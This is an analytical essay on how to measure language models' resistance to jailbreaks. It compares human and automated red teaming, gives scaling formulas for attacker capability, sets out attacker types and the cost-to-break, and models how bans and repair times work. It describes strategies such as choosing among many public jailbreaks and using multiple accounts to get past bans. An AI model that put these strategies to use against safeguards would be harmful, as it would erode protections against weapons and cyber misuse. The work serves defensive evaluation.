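The main advantage of measuring with a program is that it puts the same effort into every target. In the contest, people's submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without it in 17 of 30 comparisons, and equally often in three. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, their success rate rose from 28.8 to 43.7 per cent when a defence marked the trusted text. The defence may have made the model weaker, but more likely different people tried the two versions, or people reused attacks that had already worked on one version against the other. The automated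 search had the same budget each time. It broke every task on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71 per cent when a filter called PIGuard protected the model. That is better evidence that the filter helps, although we can't tell from it how many of those tasks a person would break.

### Why other studies disagree

In 2024, people were much better than programs at jailbreaking language models. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced red teamers to attack four defences built on Llama 3 8B. The red teamers attempted 240 goals from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests, and each person had up to 30 minutes per goal. If the first person only partly succeeded, or a reviewer rejected the result, someone else started from scratch. A jailbreak counted only if the red teamer, a reviewer and a language model all agreed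 that it had worked. Li and colleagues then ran six published automated attacks on three of the defences. The table shows the share of goals for which the attacks succeeded.

| Defence | People | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | not tested | 0% in an earlier paper |

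The automated attacks all had to succeed in a single message, while 92 per cent of successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn. The attacks also ran with their default settings, and nobody adapted them to the defences. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the results one-to-one, because human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more. Thirty minutes on each of 240 goals is 120 hours per defence, even with one person per goal.

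The programs had far lower success rates than people, but both sets of rates put the first three defences in the same order. The exception was Cygnet, a commercial model. Programs had never beaten it, so it looked stronger than circuit breakers, but people broke it more often than they broke circuit breakers. The automated result for Cygnet comes from a different team's tests, so a difference in set-up could explain part of the disagreement.

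Li and colleagues also noticed that the average time to a successful jailbreak, between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes, didn't follow the success rates. These averages leave out the failures. Counting each unbroken goal as 30 minutes gives averages of about 21.7 minutes for circuit breakers, 20.5 for Cygnet, 20.4 for LAT and 14.7 for DERTA, which ranks the defenses in the same order as the success rates do. These estimates are rough because some goals had more than one attacker.

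A year later, Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to adapt an attack to the same published defence, circuit breakers, and succeeded on every HarmBench goal they tried. Against this defence, the six stock attacks had a success rate of 8 per cent and people had a success rate of 52 per cent. But the attacking program's feedback included the probability the model gave the forbidden reply, which a person in a chat window can't see.

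Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, also found that people succeeded more often when they used automation. They analysed 214,271 attempts made by 1,674 people between February 2024 and March 2025 on 30 puzzles in Crucible, a training site where players try to get protected information out of AI systems. People solved the puzzle in 69.5 per cent of the person-puzzle pairings in which they used any automation, compared with 47.6 per cent of the manual ones.

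Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the log who was using a program. They labelled a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They then used a classifier and two language models to help label the rest. These rules partly determine the result, because someone who sends three messages and leaves counts as a manual failure, while people rarely get into the automated group without some persistence. People who can write an attack program are probably also more skilled.

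Puzzle difficulty doesn't explain the gap. Mulla and colleagues point out that people tend to automate the harder puzzles, which should lower automation's success rate. Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, although on many of them only a handful of people used it.

Automated sessions probably succeed more often largely because they make more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. On the hardest puzzle, 0.03 per cent of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, a session of eight would have a 0.2 per cent chance of at least one success, and a session of 472 would have a 13 per cent chance. Successful manual sessions were faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but few people write a program for a puzzle they can solve that quickly by hand, so the automated sessions probably involved harder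 puzzles.

*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (2025) and a summary of it by its publisher, Scale AI, suggest that automated attackers are about as successful as human red teamers. The researchers first jailbreak a capable model so that it agrees to attack others. Scale AI reports success rates of 93 and 91 per cent for two such attackers against GPT-4o, compared with 98 per cent for human red teamers. A later attacker reached 97.5 per cent. However, nearly every attacker succeeded against GPT-4o, so the test had little room to show a difference. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time, the best attacker reached only 60.5 per cent.

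Some studies use old human attacks in place of people. In 2023 Chao and colleagues compared PAIR, an automated attacker, with the ten most successful templates from a public collection, and conceded that the comparison was not necessarily fair. Picking the ten best makes people look better than they are, but old templates can't adapt to a new target, which makes people look worse.

In each comparison where one side had far more resources, that side won. Li and colleagues' red teamers cost far more than the programs, Crucible's automated sessions had about 59 times as many attempts as the manual ones, and Nasr and colleagues compared hundreds of people with one automated run. A study that doesn't fix the budget for both sides can't show whether people or programs are better at jailbreaking.

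### The gap in ability between attacker and target

The success rate of a model-written attack also depends on which model writes it. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attackers' safety training, which often makes models refuse to help with red teaming. Each attacker tried to achieve 50 HarmBench goals using four published methods that imitate human tactics, with up to 25 attempts per goal. For each pair, they kept the result of the most successful method.

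They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Attackers with higher scores broke more goals, and success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. The typical curve across target models was

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × [logit(a) − logit(t)] − 0.79

where a and t are the exam scores of the attacker and the target, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). ASR here is the share of goals broken within the allowed attempts. When attacker and target have the same score, the formula gives 31 per cent.

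Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast how well human red teamers will do, assuming that a person would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. The success rates in the table come from the formula.

| Target's exam score | Forecast success rate for a human attacker |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The forecast is weak evidence about people. Nobody gave human attackers the exam, and the strongest attacking model scored only about 62 per cent, so the curve is based entirely on weaker attackers. The exam also partly measures the wrong skill. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with their scores in science and mathematics, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that persuasion matters. They also concede that people reuse tricks across goals, which most of these programs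 can't do.

AISI's comparison, described earlier, found almost no relation between models' science scores and their resistance to human-written attacks. Panfilov and colleagues, however, found that ability explained 83 per cent of the variation in how vulnerable targets were, after they left out four early Llama models that were much more robust than their scores predicted. Their targets ranged from a tiny open-weight model to OpenAI's o3, and a wide range makes any trend easier to see. Among leading models with similar abilities, the work a company puts into safeguards probably matters more than ability.

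A company that tests every new model with the same attacking model will see the success rate fall as its models become more capable than the attacker, even if people find the new models just as easy to jailbreak. A model already in use can also become less resistant without changing, because someone releases a better attacker. By the same formula, an attacker that scores 60 per cent would achieve 8 per cent of its goals against a target that scores 80 per cent, while an attacker that scores 80 per cent would achieve 31 per cent. Automated success rates from different years are therefore comparable only if testers report which attacking model they used and how capable it was.

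### How much searching a company can buy

OpenAI says it used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. This unit converts time on different processors into hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. The total is equivalent to running nearly 1,000 A100s for a month. At an assumed price of $1.50 per hour, the search would cost about $1.05 million, enough to pay for 10,500 hours of a red teamer's time at $100 an hour. That is about six times the human red-teaming hours Anthropic reported for its production classifiers.

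A figure in processor hours is hard to interpret. It may combine the computing used to train the attacker, run the target and judge the results, and it doesn't give the number of attempts. AISI's experts, who had inside information, often broke the same model within hours, though OpenAI's search continued after release and may not have finished when they were working. Even a large search can miss something that people find quickly.

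Automated attacks can also succeed where people have mostly failed. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated search had found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers. People had attacked those classifiers for over 3,700 hours with only one complete success.

### Why human hours no longer limit an attacker's cost

Hours without a success give a lower limit on how long similar people, working in a similar way, would need. They give no limit for a program. Schechter's cost to break is the lowest cost to anyone, so it can't be higher than the cheaper of the two:

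cost to break ≤ the smaller of (human hours × hourly wage) and (set-up cost + attempts × cost per attempt)

At $100 an hour, finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours takes $370,000 worth of people's time. If a program took 50 hours to set up at the same rate and needed 200,000 attempts at 10 cents each, it would find one for $25,000. Records of human hours can't rule out this possibility. The two costs also change differently over time, because a program gets cheaper as computing gets cheaper and attacking models improve, even if nobody finds a new kind of jailbreak.

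A company can make automated attacks more expensive by banning accounts. If it closes an account after 50 blocked requests and a new account costs the attacker 5 dollars, each blocked attempt costs an extra 10 cents. That would nearly double the cost of the program in the example, to 45,000 dollars, but would hardly affect a person who makes a few hundred careful attempts. Mulla and colleagues recommend limiting the rate of requests for the same reason.

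### People who use programs

Comparing people with programs assumes that each works alone, which is increasingly rare. In more than half of the Crucible pairings that involved automation, the same person also worked by hand. One of the human red teamers in Li and colleagues' 2024 study mentioned using another chatbot to write material for the attacks. AISI's experts use their own program to send thousands of prompts. Conversely, the automated attacks in OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 reuse strategies from the company's own red-teaming exercises.

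Mulla and colleagues conclude that people should look for promising ideas and let programs try the variations. Their data don't show that this works better than automation alone. Pairings that mixed manual and automated work succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time, against 76.9 per cent for pure automation. People may mix methods mainly on puzzles where their first approach has failed, which would lower the rate for mixed work. Randomly assigning people to work with or without a program would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

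*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgment, partly because red teaming has no standard way to measure success. Keeping people involved also helps in measuring effort, because a program running alone will miss whatever a skilled person would have thought to try next. But a test in which people type everything by hand will overestimate the time a serious attacker needs, since that attacker can use the same programs as a red teamer. Developers can get closer to the real effort by giving experts the best programs available and recording their working hours, the number of automated attempts and the models that generated them.

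## Checking a measure against real attackers

Companies and contest organisers recruit the people in their tests, give them instructions and often pay them. People who attack a released model choose their own target, can look up what others have found, and may lose their accounts if the company notices. A measure taken before release can predict these attackers' success only if it reflects how they work.

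### Four types of attacker

Attackers differ most in how they get a jailbreak and how many answers they need from the model. The table lists the measures that best describe each of four types of attacker.

| Attacker | How they work | What decides whether they succeed | Measure that fits best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | Uses a published jailbreak and gives up after a few attempts | Whether any public method still works that day | Time to the first public jailbreak, and the time the developer takes to block it |
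| Persistent amateur | Keeps rewording one request, by hand or with a simple program | How many attempts the company allows | ASR@k, with k set to that number |
| Skilled individual | Reads the refusals, changes approach and invents methods | Hours of work, and how fast they learn | Time to the first jailbreak, counting those who gave up |
| Funded team | Needs help with a long project, and can pay for experts, programs and new accounts | The cost of a method that keeps working | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |

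ASR@k suits the persistent amateur because someone who keeps rewording a request improves little between attempts. Skilled individuals do improve, so hours spent are a better guide than the number of attempts. A funded team can divide the effort of developing a universal jailbreak across all the answers its project needs. Copiers use jailbreaks that somebody else developed, so their own skill and persistence matter much less.

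The types describe behaviour, so one attacker can fit more than one type. In January 2025 Google reported on misuse of its Gemini models. According to Computer Weekly, one of the attackers that copied public jailbreak prompts into Gemini was an "APT" (advanced persistent threat), a well-resourced hacking group that often works for a government. Such a group could probably afford to develop its own jailbreaks, but it has a reason to pay for new ones only when the free public ones have stopped working.

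People who copy jailbreaks may also be more dangerous than they used to be. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they orchestrate the work, and no longer in technical skill. The finding concerns hacking skill, not jailbreaking skill, but it suggests that someone who borrows a jailbreak now needs less expertise to do harm with it.

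### Evidence that attackers reuse jailbreaks

The best-known collection of jailbreaks from real users is Shen and colleagues' *Do Anything Now*, which covers the early years of public chatbots and is now dated. It contains 1,405 jailbreak prompts and 13,735 other prompts, according to *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025). *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues identified 131 communities that shared jailbreaks on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. The prompts relied on a few recurring strategies, such as personas and fictional settings.

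*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a website, JailbreakChat, that made reuse even easier from early 2023 to 2024. People uploaded universal jailbreaks, the site vetted them briefly, and users voted each one up or down depending on whether it worked. The page listed the most popular first, so newcomers could start with a method many others had already tested. The votes roughly record which jailbreaks kept working, but they don't show how many people used each one or what they asked for.

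Google's 2025 report gives some evidence about people with harmful aims. Fortune (2025) describes a group that tried several public jailbreak prompts to get Gemini to write a tool for flooding websites with traffic. Google said that its safety responses restricted the content and that it had seen only a "handful" of such low-effort cases.

People can reuse jailbreaks that were never posted on a public website. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can get help with weapons, explosives and planning attacks. One competent instructor can teach many beginners to copy a method this way, and the developer may never see it in public.

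This evidence shows that copying is common, but not what share of attackers copy. A company recognises a known prompt much more easily than a new one, so its reports probably miss people who invented their own methods and overstate copying. Collections of shared prompts have the same bias because they leave out people who keep their jailbreaks to themselves.

### A non-expert with 70 known jailbreaks

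Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, modelled a copier who has many known jailbreaks and doesn't know which to use. They tested 70 jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models. Their program tried one jailbreak on each of 9,036 practice requests and gradually favoured the jailbreaks that worked. Trying every jailbreak on every practice request would take about 630,000 queries per model, which could get the attacker detected. They then measured the program's success on 1,239 new requests.

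With five jailbreaks per new request, the success rate averaged 97 per cent across the 15 models. Jailbreaking doesn't account for all of this, because the models gave harmful answers to 44 per cent of the requests without a jailbreak. The most effective single jailbreak raised that rate from 44 to 73 per cent. Judge errors may also have contributed. The judge was right about 94.7 per cent of a set of labelled replies. If it wrongly counted 5 per cent of failed attempts as successes, and its mistakes were independent, it would report a success for about 23 per cent of the requests on which all five attempts failed.

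When Shukla and colleagues limited the program to the ten least effective of the 70 jailbreaks, it still succeeded about half the time, compared with about 20 per cent for picking from the ten at random. Blocking only the most popular public jailbreak may therefore do little to stop a copier who has a long list and some way to choose from it.

Commercial systems are harder to attack this way. The program learned which jailbreaks to favour on a small Llama model from 2024, then attacked xAI's Grok and succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Shukla and colleagues call this test preliminary, and the result varied a lot with Grok's settings and the time of day. The success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests Grok would have answered with no jailbreak. The program sent only single messages, so it can't represent someone who keeps up a conversation.

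For copiers, the most useful attempt-based measure is therefore ASR@k with a small k, such as five, using current public jailbreaks against the whole protected system. Fixed benchmarks approximate this measure. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), developers may increasingly configure their systems to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks. A good score would then mainly show resistance to copiers, who use those prompts.

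### How bans set the number of attempts

Testers choose k, but after release the company's defences largely determine how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and gets the account banned with probability q, and the attacker continues until one or the other happens. The chance of success before the ban is

p / (p + q)

If p is 0.5 per cent and q is 2 per cent, the attacker succeeds 20 per cent of the time and makes an average of 40 attempts per account. With no bans, 1,000 attempts would succeed 99 per cent of the time. For this attacker, ASR@1000 greatly overstates the risk, and a k of about 40 is more realistic. The choice of k also affects which attacks a developer should worry about, because Feng and colleagues found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as k grows.

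Ten accounts raise the chance of success from 20 to 89 per cent. Bans therefore do much more to stop an amateur with one account than a funded team that can open new ones cheaply. If the company detects attempts more often, raising q to 10 per cent, the chance falls to 5 per cent with one account and 39 per cent with ten. To estimate q, a company would need to count the attempts that banned accounts made before it caught them and estimate how many attackers it never caught.

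Rate limits make a jailbreak take longer. Someone who needs 1,000 attempts and can make 100 a day has to work for ten days, during which the company may notice the pattern or change its safeguards.

Monitoring also limits what an attacker can do with a jailbreak after finding it. Anthropic's description of the safeguards for Fable 5 lists classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring, which reviews conversations after they happen. Suppose a universal jailbreak always gets an answer, but each answer carries a 2 per cent risk of a ban. The chance of getting 100 answers on one account is only 13 per cent. Finding a universal jailbreak is therefore only part of the effort for a funded team, which also has to keep using it without losing its accounts.

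### How repairs reset the clock

A copier needs a public jailbreak that works today. Suppose it takes T days on average for someone to publish a working jailbreak, the developer blocks it after R days, and the search then starts again. The share of time during which copiers have a working method is

R / (T + R)

| Days until someone publishes a jailbreak (T) | Days until the developer blocks it (R) | Share of time a copier can succeed |
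| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 18 | 38% |
| 30 | 3 | 9% |
| 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 5% |

Halving the repair time protects against copiers as well as doubling the time to the first public jailbreak. It may also be easier, because it depends on the company's own staff rather than on outsiders' ingenuity. The formula overstates the protection if several public jailbreaks work at once or if a repair blocks only the exact wording reported.

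Published repair times are rare. In the best-documented case, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and the US government restricted the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended access for all users, trained a new classifier and restored the model on 1 July. The repair took less than three weeks, but the public could not use the jailbreak during that time.

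The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. If attempts are independent and up to 1 per cent get through, someone who copies the technique and tries three times has at most a 3 per cent chance of success, while someone who tries 100 times could have a 63 per cent chance. Anthropic says the model may reveal something in the remaining cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

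Developers may never fix some jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The article proposes an independent clearinghouse that would publish how frequent and severe jailbreaks are and how long each developer takes to fix them. Researchers could use those figures to estimate both T and R.

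Each repair also creates a new version of the system, so hours people spent attacking the old version can't be counted as work on the new one. In a survival analysis, testers should treat attackers who were still trying when the repair was made as censored then, and start a new curve. Attackers keep what they have learned, so the hazard for the new version may be high from the start. AISI, for example, expected to find jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 similar to those OpenAI had just blocked.

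Publishing a jailbreak raises its risk even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work and the finder keeps it confidential, and the full score if it is already public. Anthropic also measures the attacker's gain relative to the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak can become less serious as other models gain the same capabilities.

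### What happened after release

The time to the first jailbreak depends heavily on the definition of success, as the case of Fable 5 shows. Shortly after its launch on 9 June, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past its safeguards and published screenshots on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treats the safeguards as broken.

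Anthropic disagreed, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the replies didn't come from Fable 5, which hands sensitive requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Its spokesperson said that people have long been able to coax nearly all language models past their own refusals, and that doing so leaves the separate classifiers intact. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past its safeguards to produce dangerous content. Outsiders can't repeat that review because they don't have the logs.

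The Amazon finding was different because Anthropic confirmed that the technique worked. The technique led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it named could produce the same demonstration.

| What counts as a jailbreak | Time from launch to first success | How well established |
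| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting past the model's own refusals | Days | Claimed with screenshots, and disputed by Anthropic |
| Getting past the classifiers on a narrow task | Three days at most | Confirmed by Anthropic, which rates it as minor |
| A universal jailbreak | None known by 30 June | Stated by Anthropic |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the public had been able to use the model for only three days in the three weeks since launch. Timm and colleagues' later failure to find a universal jailbreak is better evidence of resistance than the record of those first three weeks.

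Part of the confusion after a launch comes from people attacking different subjects. Davies (2025) says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at AISI needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A toxic reply posted within an hour of the launch therefore does not contradict a developer's claim that its protections against biological weapons are strong. A record of jailbreaks after release needs a separate entry for each subject.

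Coverage of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how easily results from before and after a model's release get mixed up. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported its public release on 9 July under a headline about AISI finding universal jailbreaks "within hours", and compared this with the events that took Fable 5 offline. But AISI found those jailbreaks in tests before release, so the hours don't measure how long the public version lasted. The two cases also differ in scope, because Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was narrow, while AISI's were universal within cybersecurity.

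Published tests don't fully support a July 2026 claim that one technique worked on all the leading models. AI Frontiers reports that combinations of simple public techniques produced universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. AISI has broken every system it has examined, but not necessarily with the same jailbreak. To verify the claim, independent testers would have to try nearly the same method on each company's current system, with the same goals, and confirm that the replies were useful.

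Developers' misuse reports cover actual harm but can't be used to rank models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model.

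That may be because Fable 5's safeguards are stronger, but the public could use the model for only about 65 of the 274 days the report covers. Criminals may also prefer cheaper models. Anthropic also chose which cases to describe. CyberScoop quotes Anthropic as saying that they "aren't typical misuse" but some of the most notable examples, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them.

### A study that could settle the question

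To find out which measure best predicts what happens after release, researchers would need to score many models beforehand and follow each one afterwards. The same testers would apply all three measures to every model, using the same goals and judge. They would calculate ASR@k with k set to the number of attempts an attacker can make before being banned, estimate the time to the first jailbreak by paying attackers to work for a fixed number of hours, and record the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with and without automated help. The researchers would keep some attacks secret so that developers couldn't train models to refuse them, and would publish their predictions before each release.

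After release, the researchers would record the days until the first verified jailbreak in each subject. They would count a jailbreak as verified only if someone other than the finder and the developer had repeated it on the public version. They would also need access to reports that finders can't publish. According to AI Frontiers, the bug bounties for jailbreaks on weapons topics require participants to keep their findings confidential, so a model with a generous bounty could seem to last longer only because its jailbreaks stay private.

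The second outcome would be misuse, but a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it. Researchers could reduce this problem by having the same reviewers read a random sample of suspicious conversations from each company and reporting how many contained useful help with serious harm.

Researchers would also need to adjust for how much attention a model gets from attackers and for changes to its safeguards. A popular model attracts more attackers, so its first jailbreak comes sooner even if the model is harder to break. The number of hostile attempts is a better measure of attention than the number of users, but only the developer can count them. Researchers should end each observation period when the developer changes the safeguards or withdraws the model, and start a new one for the next version.

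The Cox model that Talokar and colleagues used for languages would suit this data. It would estimate how much the hazard of a verified jailbreak changes when a model's score on one of the measures changes by one standard deviation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs roughly

events = 7.84 / [(ln H)² × (1 − r²)]

where events are verified jailbreaks, H is the factor by which the hazard changes, and r² is the share of the variation in one measure that the other measures explain. If a measure doubles the hazard and has no overlap with the others, 17 events are enough. But all three measures reflect the strength of the same safeguards, so they probably overlap a lot. With an r² of 0.64, the study needs 46 events, and if the measure raises the hazard by only half, it needs 133.

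There are too few leading models to test a measure by how well it ranks them, and the models aren't independent. Anthropic released Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026, and any safeguards they share will tend to fail together. With four models, a useless measure would rank them perfectly by chance about 4 per cent of the time. Among three independent useless measures, there is a 12 per cent chance that at least one would do so.

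Nobody appears to have published such a study. Davies called his team's measure, the time they take to attack a model, "pretty rough" and said they were working on better ones. Few models, if any, have public scores on all three measures, so researchers can't yet assemble a useful sample from old reports.

A single company could learn more quickly from its own traffic. Suppose it has two versions of a classifier that both meet its standard for release, but one does better on ASR@k and the other takes longer to jailbreak universally. It could randomly assign accounts to each version and compare how many dangerous replies get through. Random assignment would balance attention and the mix of attackers, and thousands of copiers and amateurs would supply the data. Funded teams are probably too rare to show up in useful numbers, so the company would still have to estimate their chances of success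 from expert tests.
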